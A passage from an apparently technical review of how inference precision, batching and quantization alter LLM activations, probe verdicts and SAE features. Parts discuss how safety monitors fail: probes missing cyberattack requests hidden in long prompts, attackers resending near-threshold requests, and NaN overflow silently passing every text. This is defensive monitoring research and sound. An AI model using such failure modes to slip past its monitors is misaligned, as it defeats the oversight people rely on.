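These are measurements of outputs, but Yuan and colleagues also compared the probability of the chosen token before the texts diverged, which is closer to a measure of the activations. That probability varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. They suggest that small batches accumulate more rounding errors because they need more sequential steps. Another possible explanation, based on Thinking Machines' account, is that kernels split their sums most often when batches are small.

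Their remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in bf16 but converts each to fp32 just before use and does all arithmetic in fp32. It uses 34 percent less memory than ordinary fp32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged. The work later appeared at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Zhu and colleagues ran five models of 8 to 32 billion parameters in fp32 on an H100 as a reference. They then fed the same tokens to lower-precision runs, so that differences in text would not affect the comparison, and measured the mean squared error (MSE) of the activations at every layer. In each layer, they separated newly added rounding error from error carried over from earlier layers and error read from the KV cache.

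The total error grew exponentially with depth, and some layers added much more than others. Repairing only the worst one or two layers would not have been enough, because even 1 percent of the bf16 error was above the level at which answers began to change. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, with error measured on the normalized vector after the last layer. An answer counts as changed if it differs from the anchor's answer on a set of 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions.

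| Method | Mean squared error | Answers changed | Time per output token on an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.0013 | 8.03% | 41.7 ms |
| fp16 | 0.000026 | 3.84% | not reported |
| fp32 with LayerCast | 0.00000000016 | 0.01% | 546.5 ms |
| HEAL-Base | 0.0000069 | 1.36% | 47.5 ms |
| HEAL | 0.000000013 | 0.07% | 91.7 ms |

fp16 has three more mantissa bits than bf16, so its rounding steps are 8 times smaller, which should reduce the squared error by a factor of 64. The actual factor is 50 here and ranges from 23 to 54 across the five models. This supports the view that most of the error is ordinary rounding at the resolution of the format.

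Zhu and colleagues' remedy, HEAL, keeps extra precision without doing everything in fp32. It stores queries, keys and values as 16-bit integers with scale factors, and splits each number that enters a matrix multiplication into a main fp16 part and a small remainder. HEAL takes about twice as long per token as bf16, whereas fp32 with LayerCast takes 13 times as long on this GPU.

The reduced version, HEAL-Base, may suit interpretability work better. It keeps the residual stream in fp32 and does the matrix multiplications in fp16. In this test it reduced the error almost 200-fold and added 14 percent to the time per token. It would not make activations bitwise repeatable, but few methods that read the residual stream should need that.

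The exponential growth that Zhu and colleagues report is in absolute error, while Khatri, who found almost no growth between blocks, divides the error by the length of the activation. Both results can be true because the residual stream usually gets longer with depth as layers add to it. If it becomes 10 times longer and the relative error stays the same, the squared error becomes 100 times larger. Relative error is more useful for most probes, because a probe's training data has the same scale as the activations it reads.

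### Whether the differences average out

If rounding errors were independent random noise, a researcher could reduce their effect by averaging over many runs or prompts. Averaging would not remove a systematic error, which could shift a probe's scores or change an estimated direction.

Khatri tested whether larger batches push activations steadily in one direction by comparing activations at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16. In all 224 comparisons in 16-bit formats, the distances between the three pairs of batch sizes were about equal, as one would expect if each batch size produced a fresh random error. A steady push would have made the distance from 4 to 16 about the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16.

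This test cannot detect an error that all bf16 runs share, because subtracting one run from another cancels it. Khatri's figures suggest there may be such an error. For Gemma 3 4B, the distance between two bf16 runs was about 1.1 times the distance from either to the fp32 run. If the errors were independent, the ratio would be √2, or about 1.4. A ratio of 1.1 implies that somewhat more than a third of the squared error is common to both runs. This is a rough estimate from median distances on one small model, but it suggests that averaging bf16 runs over many batch sizes would not recover the fp32 activations.

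Wimbauer and colleagues provide evidence that hardware and software also affect a model's replies in consistent ways. They ran three small models on 30 combinations of four engines, six attention backends and three GPU types, and trained classifiers to identify each component from the replies alone. Many of the prompts, such as yes/no questions and requests to repeat strings of rare characters, were chosen to produce near-ties. At temperature 0, the classifiers identified the engine, backend and GPU type correctly every time, and as few as 113 prompts were enough. With random sampling, average accuracy fell to 76–80 percent for the engine, 46–71 percent for the backend and 58–78 percent for the GPU type.

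The perfect score is less informative than it looks because, at temperature 0 with a fixed batch, each system gives the same replies every time. The classifier only has to match them to replies it has already seen. Even arbitrary rounding errors would be enough to identify a system this way, as long as they were repeatable.

Classifiers trained on batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and tested on 256 correctly identified the engine 90 to 99 percent of the time, the attention backend 77 to 97 percent and the GPU 68 to 97 percent. Guessing would be right 25, 17 and 33 percent of the time, respectively. Some of each system's error therefore seems to persist when the batch size changes. This could be partly because the engine used the same kernels at 128 and 256. We also can't rule out from text alone other differences between engines, such as default generation settings.

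The GPU itself may introduce systematic error. Cankaya's model of NVIDIA's matrix units, which reproduced the GPU's results bit for bit, cuts off the bits that do not fit, so the errors favor one direction. Zhu and colleagues assume instead that rounding errors average to zero, because standard hardware rounds to the nearest value. The bias from cutting off bits is probably small, since it occurs near the limit of fp32 precision, and the rounding to bf16 that follows introduces much larger errors.

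Averaging one prompt's activations over many batch sizes removes only the part of the error that changes with the batch. Averaging over many prompts, as researchers do to estimate a refusal direction, could also remove errors specific to an engine or GPU, if those errors point in different directions for different prompts. The fingerprinting study doesn't test whether they do, because its classifiers were trained and tested on the same prompts.

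A researcher could check for a shared offset by running a few hundred prompts through both systems and averaging the difference vectors. If each activation differs by 1 percent and the errors are independent, the average over 256 prompts should be about 16 times smaller, or 0.06 percent. If the average is well above this, the errors share an offset, which the researcher could then subtract.

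## Whether probes give the same verdicts on served activations

A linear probe scores an activation x as w·x + b, so if an engine returns x + e instead of the research run's x, the score changes by w·e. A 1 percent error in the activations could change many verdicts or almost none, depending on how many texts score close to the probe's threshold. Khatri measured how often verdicts change.

### Three models and 768 probes

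Khatri used three dense models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The texts were 10,662 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative, and 5,159 text messages, labeled as spam or not. Another 817 questions had no suitable labels, so Khatri used them only to compare activations. Each model processed every text at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, bf16 and fp16, then generated 20 tokens with greedy decoding. Khatri saved the residual stream at four depths, from the third block to the last, for the last prompt token and generated tokens 5, 10 and 20.

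The three types of probe were logistic regression, which is linear, and small neural networks with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained 864 probes, one for every combination of model, labeled dataset, number format, depth, position and probe type, all on activations from batch size 4. Gemma's failure in fp16 ruled out 96, and Khatri tested the other 768 on activations from the remaining batch sizes and formats.

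The table gives the median relative L2 distance between two runs at the last prompt token.

| Difference between the runs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, both in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |
| Batch size, both in fp16 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | overflow |
| Batch size, both in bf16 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |
| fp32 against bf16 | 0.010 | 0.0085 | 0.0044 |

The fp16 distances are about an eighth of the bf16 ones, as three extra mantissa bits would predict. In bf16, changing the batch size moved the activations slightly further than converting from fp32 did. Only the Gemma figures allow a clean comparison, because the two larger models did not fit on the same GPU in fp32 and Khatri ran them on another. The margin for Gemma was 11 percent, too little to generalize from. But if the two distances are roughly equal, a company gains little by training its probe in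 bf16 to match the server unless it can also match the batch sizes. Probes trained in different formats reached accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

Khatri took the 50 directions in which activations vary most from text to text and found that the errors were largest in much the same directions (a rank correlation of 0.88), so we cannot assume that the errors lie in directions a probe ignores. If probes give stable verdicts, it is because most texts score well away from the threshold.

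### Verdicts on prompts and on replies

The verdict flip rate is the share of texts on which the same probe gives different verdicts in two runs. Khatri measured it with probes trained on the last layer's fp32 activations. Applying them to the same test texts in 174 pairs of runs gave 488,070 comparisons at each position.

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all texts | Generated tokens matched | Generated tokens differed |
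|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the prompt, where both runs read identical text, 0.076 percent of verdicts differed, or about one in 1,300. The largest change in accuracy in any prompt test was 0.47 percentage points, or five film reviews out of 1,066.

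At generated token 20, about 96 percent of the flipped verdicts came from replies that had diverged, which made up about a fifth of the comparisons. Where the tokens matched, the flip rate was about 0.15 percent, twice the rate at the prompt. Some of that increase may come from replies that differed only between the positions Khatri saved. The probes' accuracy on matching replies also fell, from 94.6 percent at the prompt to 87.7 percent at token 20, which suggests that more texts scored close to the threshold.

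The labels in these tests describe the prompt. A film review is positive or negative however the model continues it, so the correct verdict stays the same when the reply changes. If a monitor judges the reply itself, the correct verdict can change, because one reply to a request can contain something harmful when another doesn't, so the 12.9 percent figure is not an error rate for such a monitor.

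Generated tokens changed more often than probe verdicts. In bf16, a change of batch size altered 0.14 percent of probe verdicts at the prompt and the first generated token for 2.1 percent of texts. Training a probe pushes its two classes apart, but a model's two most likely next tokens can score almost the same because many sentences can continue equally well in several ways. By token 20, 25 percent of the bf16 replies differed, compared with 3.6 percent in fp16 and none in fp32.

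Verdicts that depend on the model's output are therefore at risk of changing on a real engine too. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* examined whether batching in vLLM changes a model's decision to refuse. Of 55 suspected cases, 22 changed again with the standard kernels and none did with vLLM's batch-invariant setting. These cases were picked because they seemed likely to flip, so the 22 in 55 rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary requests flip.

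### What accuracy hides

At token 20, 2.76 percent of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average. Accuracy can move less because corrected verdicts offset new errors. For example, if 15 verdicts in 1,000 change from right to wrong and 12 change from wrong to right, 2.7 percent of verdicts change but accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points.

The flips in Khatri's data nearly cancel in this way. At token 20, 6,671 verdicts changed from the first class to the second, and 6,813 changed in the opposite direction. The probes' ranking of the texts barely changed, with AUROC shifting by at most 0.05 points.

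The hidden changes in verdicts matter when a probe is used to make decisions about individual cases. If a company suspends accounts based on a probe, for example, each changed verdict concerns a particular user. A researcher who reports that a layer encodes sentiment with 87 percent accuracy can ignore the changes, because that claim is about the whole set of texts.

Khatri trained each probe only once, so the study doesn't measure how much the results would vary with a different random starting point. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison, with each type of probe trained from 100 starting points. On public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, the best of the 100 had an AUROC 1.1 points above the median on average. The models and tasks differ from Khatri's, and the best of 100 is an extreme case. Still, 1.1 points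 is about 20 times the largest change Khatri saw from rounding, so the random starting point probably affects a probe's ranking more than the engine does.

### One million prompts and one million replies

At the overall flip rate of 0.076 percent, about 760 verdicts would change per million prompts. The rate for replies read at token 20 is 2.76 percent, or about 27,600 changed verdicts per million replies.

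These averages are too low for a bf16 server because they include fp32 runs, where nothing changed, and fp16 runs, where little changed. Khatri's separate rates give the following counts.

| Difference between the runs | Changed verdicts per million prompts | Replies per million that differ | Changed verdicts per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, both in bf16 | 1,430 | 258,000 | 36,300 |
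| fp32 against bf16 | 1,170 | 326,000 | 43,700 |
| Batch size, both in fp16 | 180 | 37,000 | 6,300 |
| Batch size, both in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, about 34,000 of the 36,300 changed verdicts come from replies that differ between runs. If the company saved each reply and ran the probe on the same text both times, the 0.28 percent rate for matching tokens in bf16 would apply to every reply, and about 2,800 verdicts would change.

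Real replies are usually much longer than 20 tokens, and nearly all the long math answers that Yuan and colleagues tested in bf16 diverged at some point. So if a company generates long replies twice, most will probably differ between runs.

In fp32, no probe verdict flipped in 201,960 comparisons. But those comparisons reuse 1,870 test texts, so they do not rule out a few flips in a million different texts.

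### Strict thresholds, harder tasks and close neighbors

A misuse monitor flags far fewer texts than a spam or sentiment probe does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that combines probes with separate classifier models and flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic, or 500 exchanges per million. Two runs that each flag 500 can disagree on at most 1,000, so the table's figure of 1,430 changes is impossible for such a monitor. Its operator needs to know what share of the flags would change.

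For small errors, the flip rate is approximately

P(flip) ≈ f(t) · E|Δs|,

where f(t) is the density of scores at the threshold t and E|Δs| is the average size of the change in score between runs. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the changes have a standard deviation 1 percent as large as that of the scores. With the threshold in the middle of the curve, the probe flags 500,000 texts per million and about 3,200 verdicts change, which is 0.6 percent of the number of flags. With a threshold that flags only 500, about 14 verdicts change, but that is 2.8 percent of the flags. On this model, a stricter threshold leads to fewer changes in total and makes each flag less certain to recur.

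Khatri's results point weakly in the same direction. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the share of positive texts that the probes caught changed by up to 0.34 points, compared with 0.05 points for AUROC. Measuring that share normally involves resetting the threshold for each run, so a fixed threshold might do worse. The test sets contain only 1,066 and 804 texts, so a 1 percent rate allows about ten false positives at most, and the sets are too small to study a rate of 0.05 percent.

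Khatri infers from the balanced flips that a monitor would gain about as many false alarms as it loses detections. This is reasonable when both classes are common, but nearly every message in live traffic is harmless, so most flips would add or remove a false alarm and few would involve a real attack.

Harm is also harder to detect than spam, on which the best probes reached 99 percent accuracy at the prompt. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) trained harm probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Their F1 score was 99 percent on one benchmark but 83 and 84 percent on two others. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. A probe that makes more mistakes usually has more texts near its threshold. In the September study, accuracy at generated tokens changed more on film reviews (0.36 points) than on spam, the easier task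 (0.20 points).

*Do All LLMs Know When They're Being Harmful?* (Khatri and Dun Li Chan, August 2026) reproduces safety probes across model families. Khatri cites it as finding that batch size leaves prompt activations largely unchanged. That agrees with the September results, although the two studies share an author. Khatri says no earlier work had isolated these numerical effects and measured their effect on a probe's verdicts.

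A readout that classifies a text by the labels of the stored activations nearest to its own is probably more sensitive to small numerical changes in activations than the probes Khatri trained, because it depends on small differences in distance. Khatri compared each prompt's ten nearest neighbors in two bf16 runs and found an average overlap of 0.95, where overlap is the number of shared neighbors divided by the number of distinct neighbors across both sets. Replacing one neighbor out of ten gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, so the average would be 0.95 if about one prompt in four had a single neighbor replaced and the rest had none.

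A replaced neighbor changes the verdict only when the vote is close. One replacement can turn a six-to-four vote into a tie, but it makes no difference if nine of the ten neighbors are harmful. Larger neighborhoods were slightly more stable, with an overlap of 95.9 percent for 50 neighbors and 94.2 percent for five. Khatri did not test a nearest-neighbor classifier, so it is unknown how often its verdicts would change.

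### When the format cannot hold the activations

Gemma 3 4B fails in fp16 because its activations overflow the format and become infinite, not because of a large rounding error. Dividing or subtracting infinities gives NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through every later calculation that uses it. Khatri found NaN in every activation from the middle of the model onward and in all the output scores, at every batch size. Users have attributed the overflow to how Gemma scales its token vectors, combined with large weights after normalization.

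No threshold can compensate for this, since the activations hold no information about the text. The failure could also go unnoticed. In standard floating-point arithmetic, NaN is never greater than a number, so a monitor that flags scores above 0 would pass every text. An engineer who tested only an early layer might also miss the problem, because the prompt activations after the third block were still finite. A monitor should therefore check for infinite and NaN values before it computes a score, and raise an error if it finds any.

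### Probes in production

Kramár and colleagues describe in detail the work behind the misuse probes Google has deployed in Gemini. They do not report any numerical mismatch between the training activations and those in the live product. They stored the training activations on disk and trained the probes separately, so the two sets of activations could have differed slightly. Any difference may have been too small to notice, or perhaps nobody looked for one.

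The mismatches Kramár and colleagues report are in the inputs, and they are much larger than any that rounding caused in Khatri's tests. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 13.7 percent of short cyberattack requests, but 99.1 percent when the requests were embedded in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues reduced the long-prompt figure to 3.0 percent with a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, even though they trained it only on short prompts. A team with limited time should probably test long prompts and jailbreaks before batch sizes.

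Averaging over tokens should also reduce rounding error. If the errors at ten tokens are independent, a plain average has about a third of the error of a single token. Khatri's probes each read one token, so verdicts may flip less often than measured for probes that combine many tokens.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage system in which the probe decides only the clear cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges prompts with middling scores, about 8 percent of the total. Rounding can still move a prompt into or out of this middle range, but the final verdict changes only if Gemini disagrees with the probe. They also warn against choosing thresholds at random, because an attacker could resend a request until it passed. Changes in batch size give attackers a similar but smaller opportunity, limited to requests that already score almost exactly at a threshold.

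Anthropic's probes score the reply while the model is writing it, so the live verdict applies to the reply the user received. But if an engineer later investigates a flag by sending the same prompt again, the model may write a different reply that the probe doesn't flag. Saving the original reply avoids this.

It is unclear how far Khatri's rates apply to such systems, because the tests used only unquantized dense models in one PyTorch installation and padded every text to 128 tokens. Larger batches may not matter much, since the errors in 16-bit formats did not grow steadily with batch size. Different software could matter more, since one CUDA update in Cankaya's tests changed activations by up to 5 percent.

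The formula above gives a rough estimate for that case. It predicts that the flip rate grows in proportion to the error, which fits Khatri's results. The bf16 errors were about eight times those in fp16, and the flip rate at the prompt was also eight times higher (0.143 against 0.018 percent). If an error of about 1 percent changes 0.14 percent of verdicts, an error of 5 percent would change about 0.7 percent. This assumes that the errors are random. If the update shifted every score the same way, the flips would all go in one direction and accuracy could fall.

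A company can measure how often its own probe verdicts change by running the same saved texts through the research code and the engine. For a strict monitor, it should choose texts that score near the threshold. In the bell-curve example, only 14 verdicts in a million changed, so a random sample of 10,000 texts would most likely show no changes.

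## Whether a quantized model is still the model that was studied

Khatri's flip rates come from runs that used the same weights. A provider that quantizes a model changes the weights or rounds the activations far more coarsely than bf16 does. A researcher who studied the published weights then has to check whether the features and directions they found still exist in the served model.

### What an engine can quantize

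*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) groups quantization methods that need no retraining by what they round: only the weights, both weights and activations, or the KV cache.

Weight-only quantization stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits, and the kernel converts it back to a 16-bit number just before multiplying. At 4 bits, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model shrink from 16 GB to about 4 GB, which makes decoding faster because the GPU has less to load. A hook on such a model still returns an ordinary 16-bit vector, so its format doesn't show that the weights were rounded. The rounding errors are the same on every run, so averaging over runs doesn't remove them.

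Activation quantization rounds the vector that enters a matrix multiplication, which lets the GPU multiply two low-bit numbers. The residual stream usually stays in 16 bits. The next layer multiplies a rounded copy, so a hook on the stream captures more precise numbers than that layer uses. Some engines make the rounded copy inside a fused kernel, where a hook can't read it.

KV-cache quantization rounds keys and values when the engine stores them. Llama 3.1 8B stores 2,048 of these numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, or 128 KiB per token in bf16. A 100,000-token conversation takes 13 GB, and 8-bit storage halves that. The rounding error reaches the residual stream only through attention. An error in a key changes how much weight its token gets. Errors in values partly cancel when attention is spread over many tokens, but not when it is concentrated on one.

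If an engine's prefill uses fresh 16-bit keys and values while decode reads rounded ones from the cache, replaying a finished conversation through prefill leaves out rounding that affected the live reply. This is an inference from how attention works. The experiments on features and probes described below rounded only weights or activations, so they did not measure this effect.

### Rounding three weights

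The simplest method is round-to-nearest. For a group of weights w stored in b bits, it computes

q = 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1, s = max|w| / q, ŵ = s · round(w / s).

The step s is the gap between neighboring values that the format can store. It equals the largest absolute weight in the group divided by q. For a group with the weights 0.02, 0.5 and −1.27, the step is 0.01 at 8 bits, where q is 127, and 0.181 at 4 bits, where q is 7.

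| Weight | Steps at 8 bits | Value after rounding | Steps at 4 bits | Value after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.11, rounds to 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 2.76, rounds to 3 | 0.544 |
| −1.27 | −127 | −1.27 | −7 | −1.27 |

The 8-bit values are exact because these weights happen to be multiples of 0.01. At 4 bits, any weight in the group below 0.091 rounds to zero, including the smallest one here. If that weight multiplies an activation of 40, the layer's output loses 0.8.

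### SAE features from 8 bits down to 4

Duan ran the same Wikipedia text through a model before and after round-to-nearest quantization and passed both sets of activations through the same SAE, without retraining it. For each feature, Duan computed the correlation across tokens between its values before and after quantization. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" below 0.5. If rounding only adds independent noise to a feature, the variance of the noise is 23 percent of the feature's original variance at a correlation of 0.9, and three times the original variance at 0.5.

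The test covered the 5,688 features of Pythia-70M and the 7,144 of Gemma-2-2B that were active on more than one token in a thousand.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: survived | Damaged | Perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: survived | Damaged | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
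| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Features blur before they break. At 6 bits nearly half of Gemma's features were degraded and none was damaged.

These percentages depend heavily on the layer. The Pythia figures come from layer 4, where only 38 percent of features survived quantization to 5 bits. At layer 2, 94.7 percent survived at 5 bits and 99.95 percent at 6 bits. Duan treats the layer 2 result as a sign that the decline is not limited to one layer. Survival falls at both layers, but by such different amounts that no single rate describes the model. The rate also depends on the threshold for counting a feature as surviving. At 6 bits, layer 4 keeps 80 percent of its features with a threshold of 0.8 and 44 percent with a threshold of 0.95.

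A researcher can predict fairly well which features are at risk from quantization. In Gemma, 5 percent of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived quantization to 6 bits, compared with 92 percent in the highest quarter. A simple classifier that used only statistics from the unquantized model predicted survival with an AUROC of 0.97. Weak features seem to be lost to rounding error first, so a team that depends on a few strong ones has less to worry about than the averages suggest.

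When Gemma was quantized to 7 bits, its perplexity improved even though 18.7 percent of its features degraded. The improvement appeared in each of five random subsets of the text. With longer context windows, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, where barely half of the features survived. Duan suggests that mild rounding may act as regularization but gives no evidence for this mechanism.

But the unquantized baseline looks wrong. Duan's original Gemma has a perplexity of 458 on short blocks of text and 46 on windows of 2,048 tokens. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured 8.73 for the same model at that window length. They began every window with Gemma's start-of-text token, and the gap could be explained if Duan's runs left it out. Whatever the cause, a small disturbance could easily help a model that is predicting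 this badly, and the survival rates for Gemma may reflect an unusual state of the model.

The broader point holds without the improvement. Pythia at 7 bits is a less striking but probably sounder example. Its perplexity rose by only 2.3 percent, which an engineer might well accept, but 13.7 percent of its features degraded.

### Lost information or an SAE that no longer fits

A low correlation may mean that the quantized model has lost the information the feature carried, or that the information has shifted slightly in activation space and an SAE encoder trained on the original activations now detects it poorly. In the second case, the researcher needs a new SAE, but the model still represents the same things.

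Varshney found that 4-bit quantization rotated the refusal direction of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by about 15 degrees. The direction estimated from the 4-bit copy had a cosine similarity of 0.9647 with the one from the original model, compared with 0.9999 for an 8-bit copy. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the lower figure, because estimates from separate halves of the prompts, both made inside the 4-bit model, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9803 with a standard deviation of 0.0052. A detector fixed to the original direction would still register 96 percent of a shift along the new one, so most of the information remains available along the original direction. The test used only 89 prompts per class and would have missed a smaller rotation.

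Retraining the SAE is a more direct check, though the available experiment concerns pruning, which sets weights to zero instead of rounding them. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half of the targeted weights in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. The original SAEs were only slightly worse overall. For Gemma, the original scored higher (0.852 against 0.824) on a measure of how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

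If a poor fit were the main problem, the new SAEs should have been clearly better. The result is probably relevant to quantization too, because Duan found that pruning and rounding that raised perplexity by similar amounts harmed nearly the same features (a rank correlation of 0.98). But an SAE can reconstruct an activation accurately while using its features at different strengths than before. Gupte and colleagues show that the old set of features can still describe a compressed model, though a given feature may not be active on the same tokens.

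A regression could distinguish between the two explanations. For each blurred feature, a researcher would fit a linear map that predicts the feature's original value from the quantized activation and test it on new text. If the correlation rises back above 0.9, the information is still present and the old encoder was extracting it poorly. If it doesn't, at least the part that a linear map could recover is gone. Duan's experiment already produces the activations needed for this test.

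Correlation also doesn't detect a uniform change in a feature's strength. If a feature falls to half its strength on every token, its correlation with the original is still 1, but a monitor with a fixed threshold might stop flagging it.

It is harder to say how far the 4-bit figures apply to deployed models, because Duan's simulated rounding used one step size for each row of a weight matrix, while deployed 4-bit models often use one for every 64 or 128 weights. Methods such as GPTQ also adjust the weights not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors.

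Duan's 4-bit Gemma had 46 percent higher perplexity than the original. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu used GPTQ for 4-bit weights and also rounded the activations to 4 bits, Gemma's perplexity rose by only 9 percent. A sensible provider would choose the second model over the first, so 12 percent survival is better read as a pessimistic figure for 4-bit weights. The finding that nearly everything survives at 8 bits is more likely to carry over to production models, since better methods should only improve on it.

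### Four-bit activations

Activations are harder to round than weights because a few entries are often far larger than the rest. For example, rounding the activation (15, 1, −1, 1) to 4 bits uses a step of 15/7, or about 2.14, so the three small entries all become 0.

The usual remedy is to rotate the vector before rounding it and undo the rotation afterwards. Rotating this vector with a Hadamard matrix, for example, gives (8, 6, 8, 8). The rounding step is now 1.14, and rounding and rotating back gives (14.86, 1.14, −1.14, 1.14), where every entry is slightly wrong but none has become zero.

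Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the input of every linear layer this way and asked the models trivia questions without any documents to consult. The table shows each model with its best-tuned 4-bit setting.

| Model | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit activations | TriviaQA accuracy, 16-bit | TriviaQA accuracy, 4-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 8.36 | 56.2% | 50.3% |
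| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 | 10.86 | 35.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 | 8.67 | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 | 9.27 | 53.4% | 45.9% |

Accuracy on two sets of trivia questions fell by 10 to 23 percent of its original value, while perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent. The paper concludes that perplexity understates the damage, but percentage changes in perplexity and accuracy aren't directly comparable, so the size of the gap is weak evidence for this. Perplexity did rank the settings within a model well, since the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more trivia accuracy in 33 of 34 comparisons.

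Under its best quantization setting, each model lost 139 to 164 correct answers and gained only 44 to 58, so quantization did more than randomly change uncertain guesses. Three of the four models lost 43 to 51 percent of the answers that none of the other models knew, but only 6 to 9 percent of those that all of them knew. The model's confidence explained little of this pattern. A researcher who traces how a model recalls an obscure fact may therefore be studying something that the served copy can no longer do, even if that copy's benchmark scores look normal.

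### Deleted values and noise of equal size

Whether a researcher can treat quantization as extra noise depends on what the rounding does to small values. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this by rounding the residual stream at one block to 3 bits. They measured "induction", the ability to repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

| Change to the residual stream | Induction accuracy kept |
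|---|---|
| Rounded to 3 bits | 0.1% |
| Random noise of the same size | 68% |
| The rounding error with random signs | 70% |
| Rounded to 3 bits after rotation | 98% |

Rounding without rotation destroyed the ability, while noise of the same size left two-thirds of it. The version that gave the rounding errors random signs suggests why. When a small value rounds to zero, the error is the negative of that value, so adding it deletes the value. Flipping the error's sign doubles the value instead, which is an equally large change but preserves the signal.

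The same happens when the engine rounds every layer's input. Without rotation, rounding to 4 bits zeroed 93 to 98 percent of the entries in the input to the MLP's last matrix, and those entries held 19 to 31 percent of the vector's squared length. After a full rotation, rounding zeroed about a fifth of the entries, which held only 0.5 percent of the squared length. With the rotation, random noise did 81 to 121 percent as much harm to induction as the real error.

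Noise is not always a good stand-in for quantization error. On trivia questions, Llama-3.2-3B lost 506 of its 777 correct answers with noise matched to a rotated error, but 227 with the real error. It lost 242 when the real error's signs were randomized, so the smaller loss came from how the error's size was spread over the entries.

The rounding error from 4-bit activations also appears to be much larger than batch noise. After a full rotation, the error has 2.1 to 2.6 percent of the input's squared length, which is a relative L2 distance of about 15 percent. Changing the batch size in bf16 moved Khatri's activations by about 1 percent. The comparison is loose because the first figure describes a layer's rounded input and the second describes the residual stream, but it means that flip rates measured in bf16 shouldn't be applied to an engine with 4-bit activations. Without rotation, the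 error is also systematic. In the single-block tests, rounding lowered SAE feature values on the whole, while noise of equal size raised them, so a monitor that flags high values would miss more.

An overall similarity score is an unreliable check because it can stay high even when rounding has badly damaged the model. The paper compared activations with CKA, a standard measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. In the worst case, rounding increased perplexity by a factor of more than seven million, yet CKA was still 0.916.

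Sathyanarayanan and Xu suggest a simpler warning sign, the crest factor, which is a vector's largest entry divided by its root mean square. When it is high, one entry forces a coarse quantization step on all the others. Average crest factors were about 7 to 47 for inputs without rotation and 3.5 to 3.9 after a full rotation.

The measure helped in a case that an engineer could easily overlook. A popular rotation tool can't rotate vectors of certain lengths in one piece, and 10 of the 42 open models surveyed use at least one of those lengths. The obvious workaround is to rotate the vector in smaller blocks. On Qwen3-4B, this left the affected input with a crest factor of 7.0. A full rotation lowered it to 3.9 and cut the loss in TriviaQA accuracy from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, rotating in blocks had already lowered the crest factor to 4.1, and a full rotation made no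 clear difference.

The crest factor doesn't predict how much quantization will degrade a model, though. Qwen3-1.7B was the only model that clearly did worse on trivia without rotation than its perplexity would suggest, yet rounding deleted less of its signal than it did in Llama-3.2-3B. The experiments also simulated 4-bit arithmetic in fp16, so an engine with real low-bit kernels could behave somewhat differently, and most tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

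### Neuron counts and probes at 4 bits

Singh and Sajjad reach a more reassuring conclusion. They loaded six models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters in 16, 8 and 4 bits with bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library, and examined neurons in the first, middle and last blocks. Rounding did not noticeably increase the number of "dead" neurons, whose activation stays at or near zero on every example, although they had expected it to. In the first block of OPT-6.7B, 23.35 percent of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43 percent at 4 bits.

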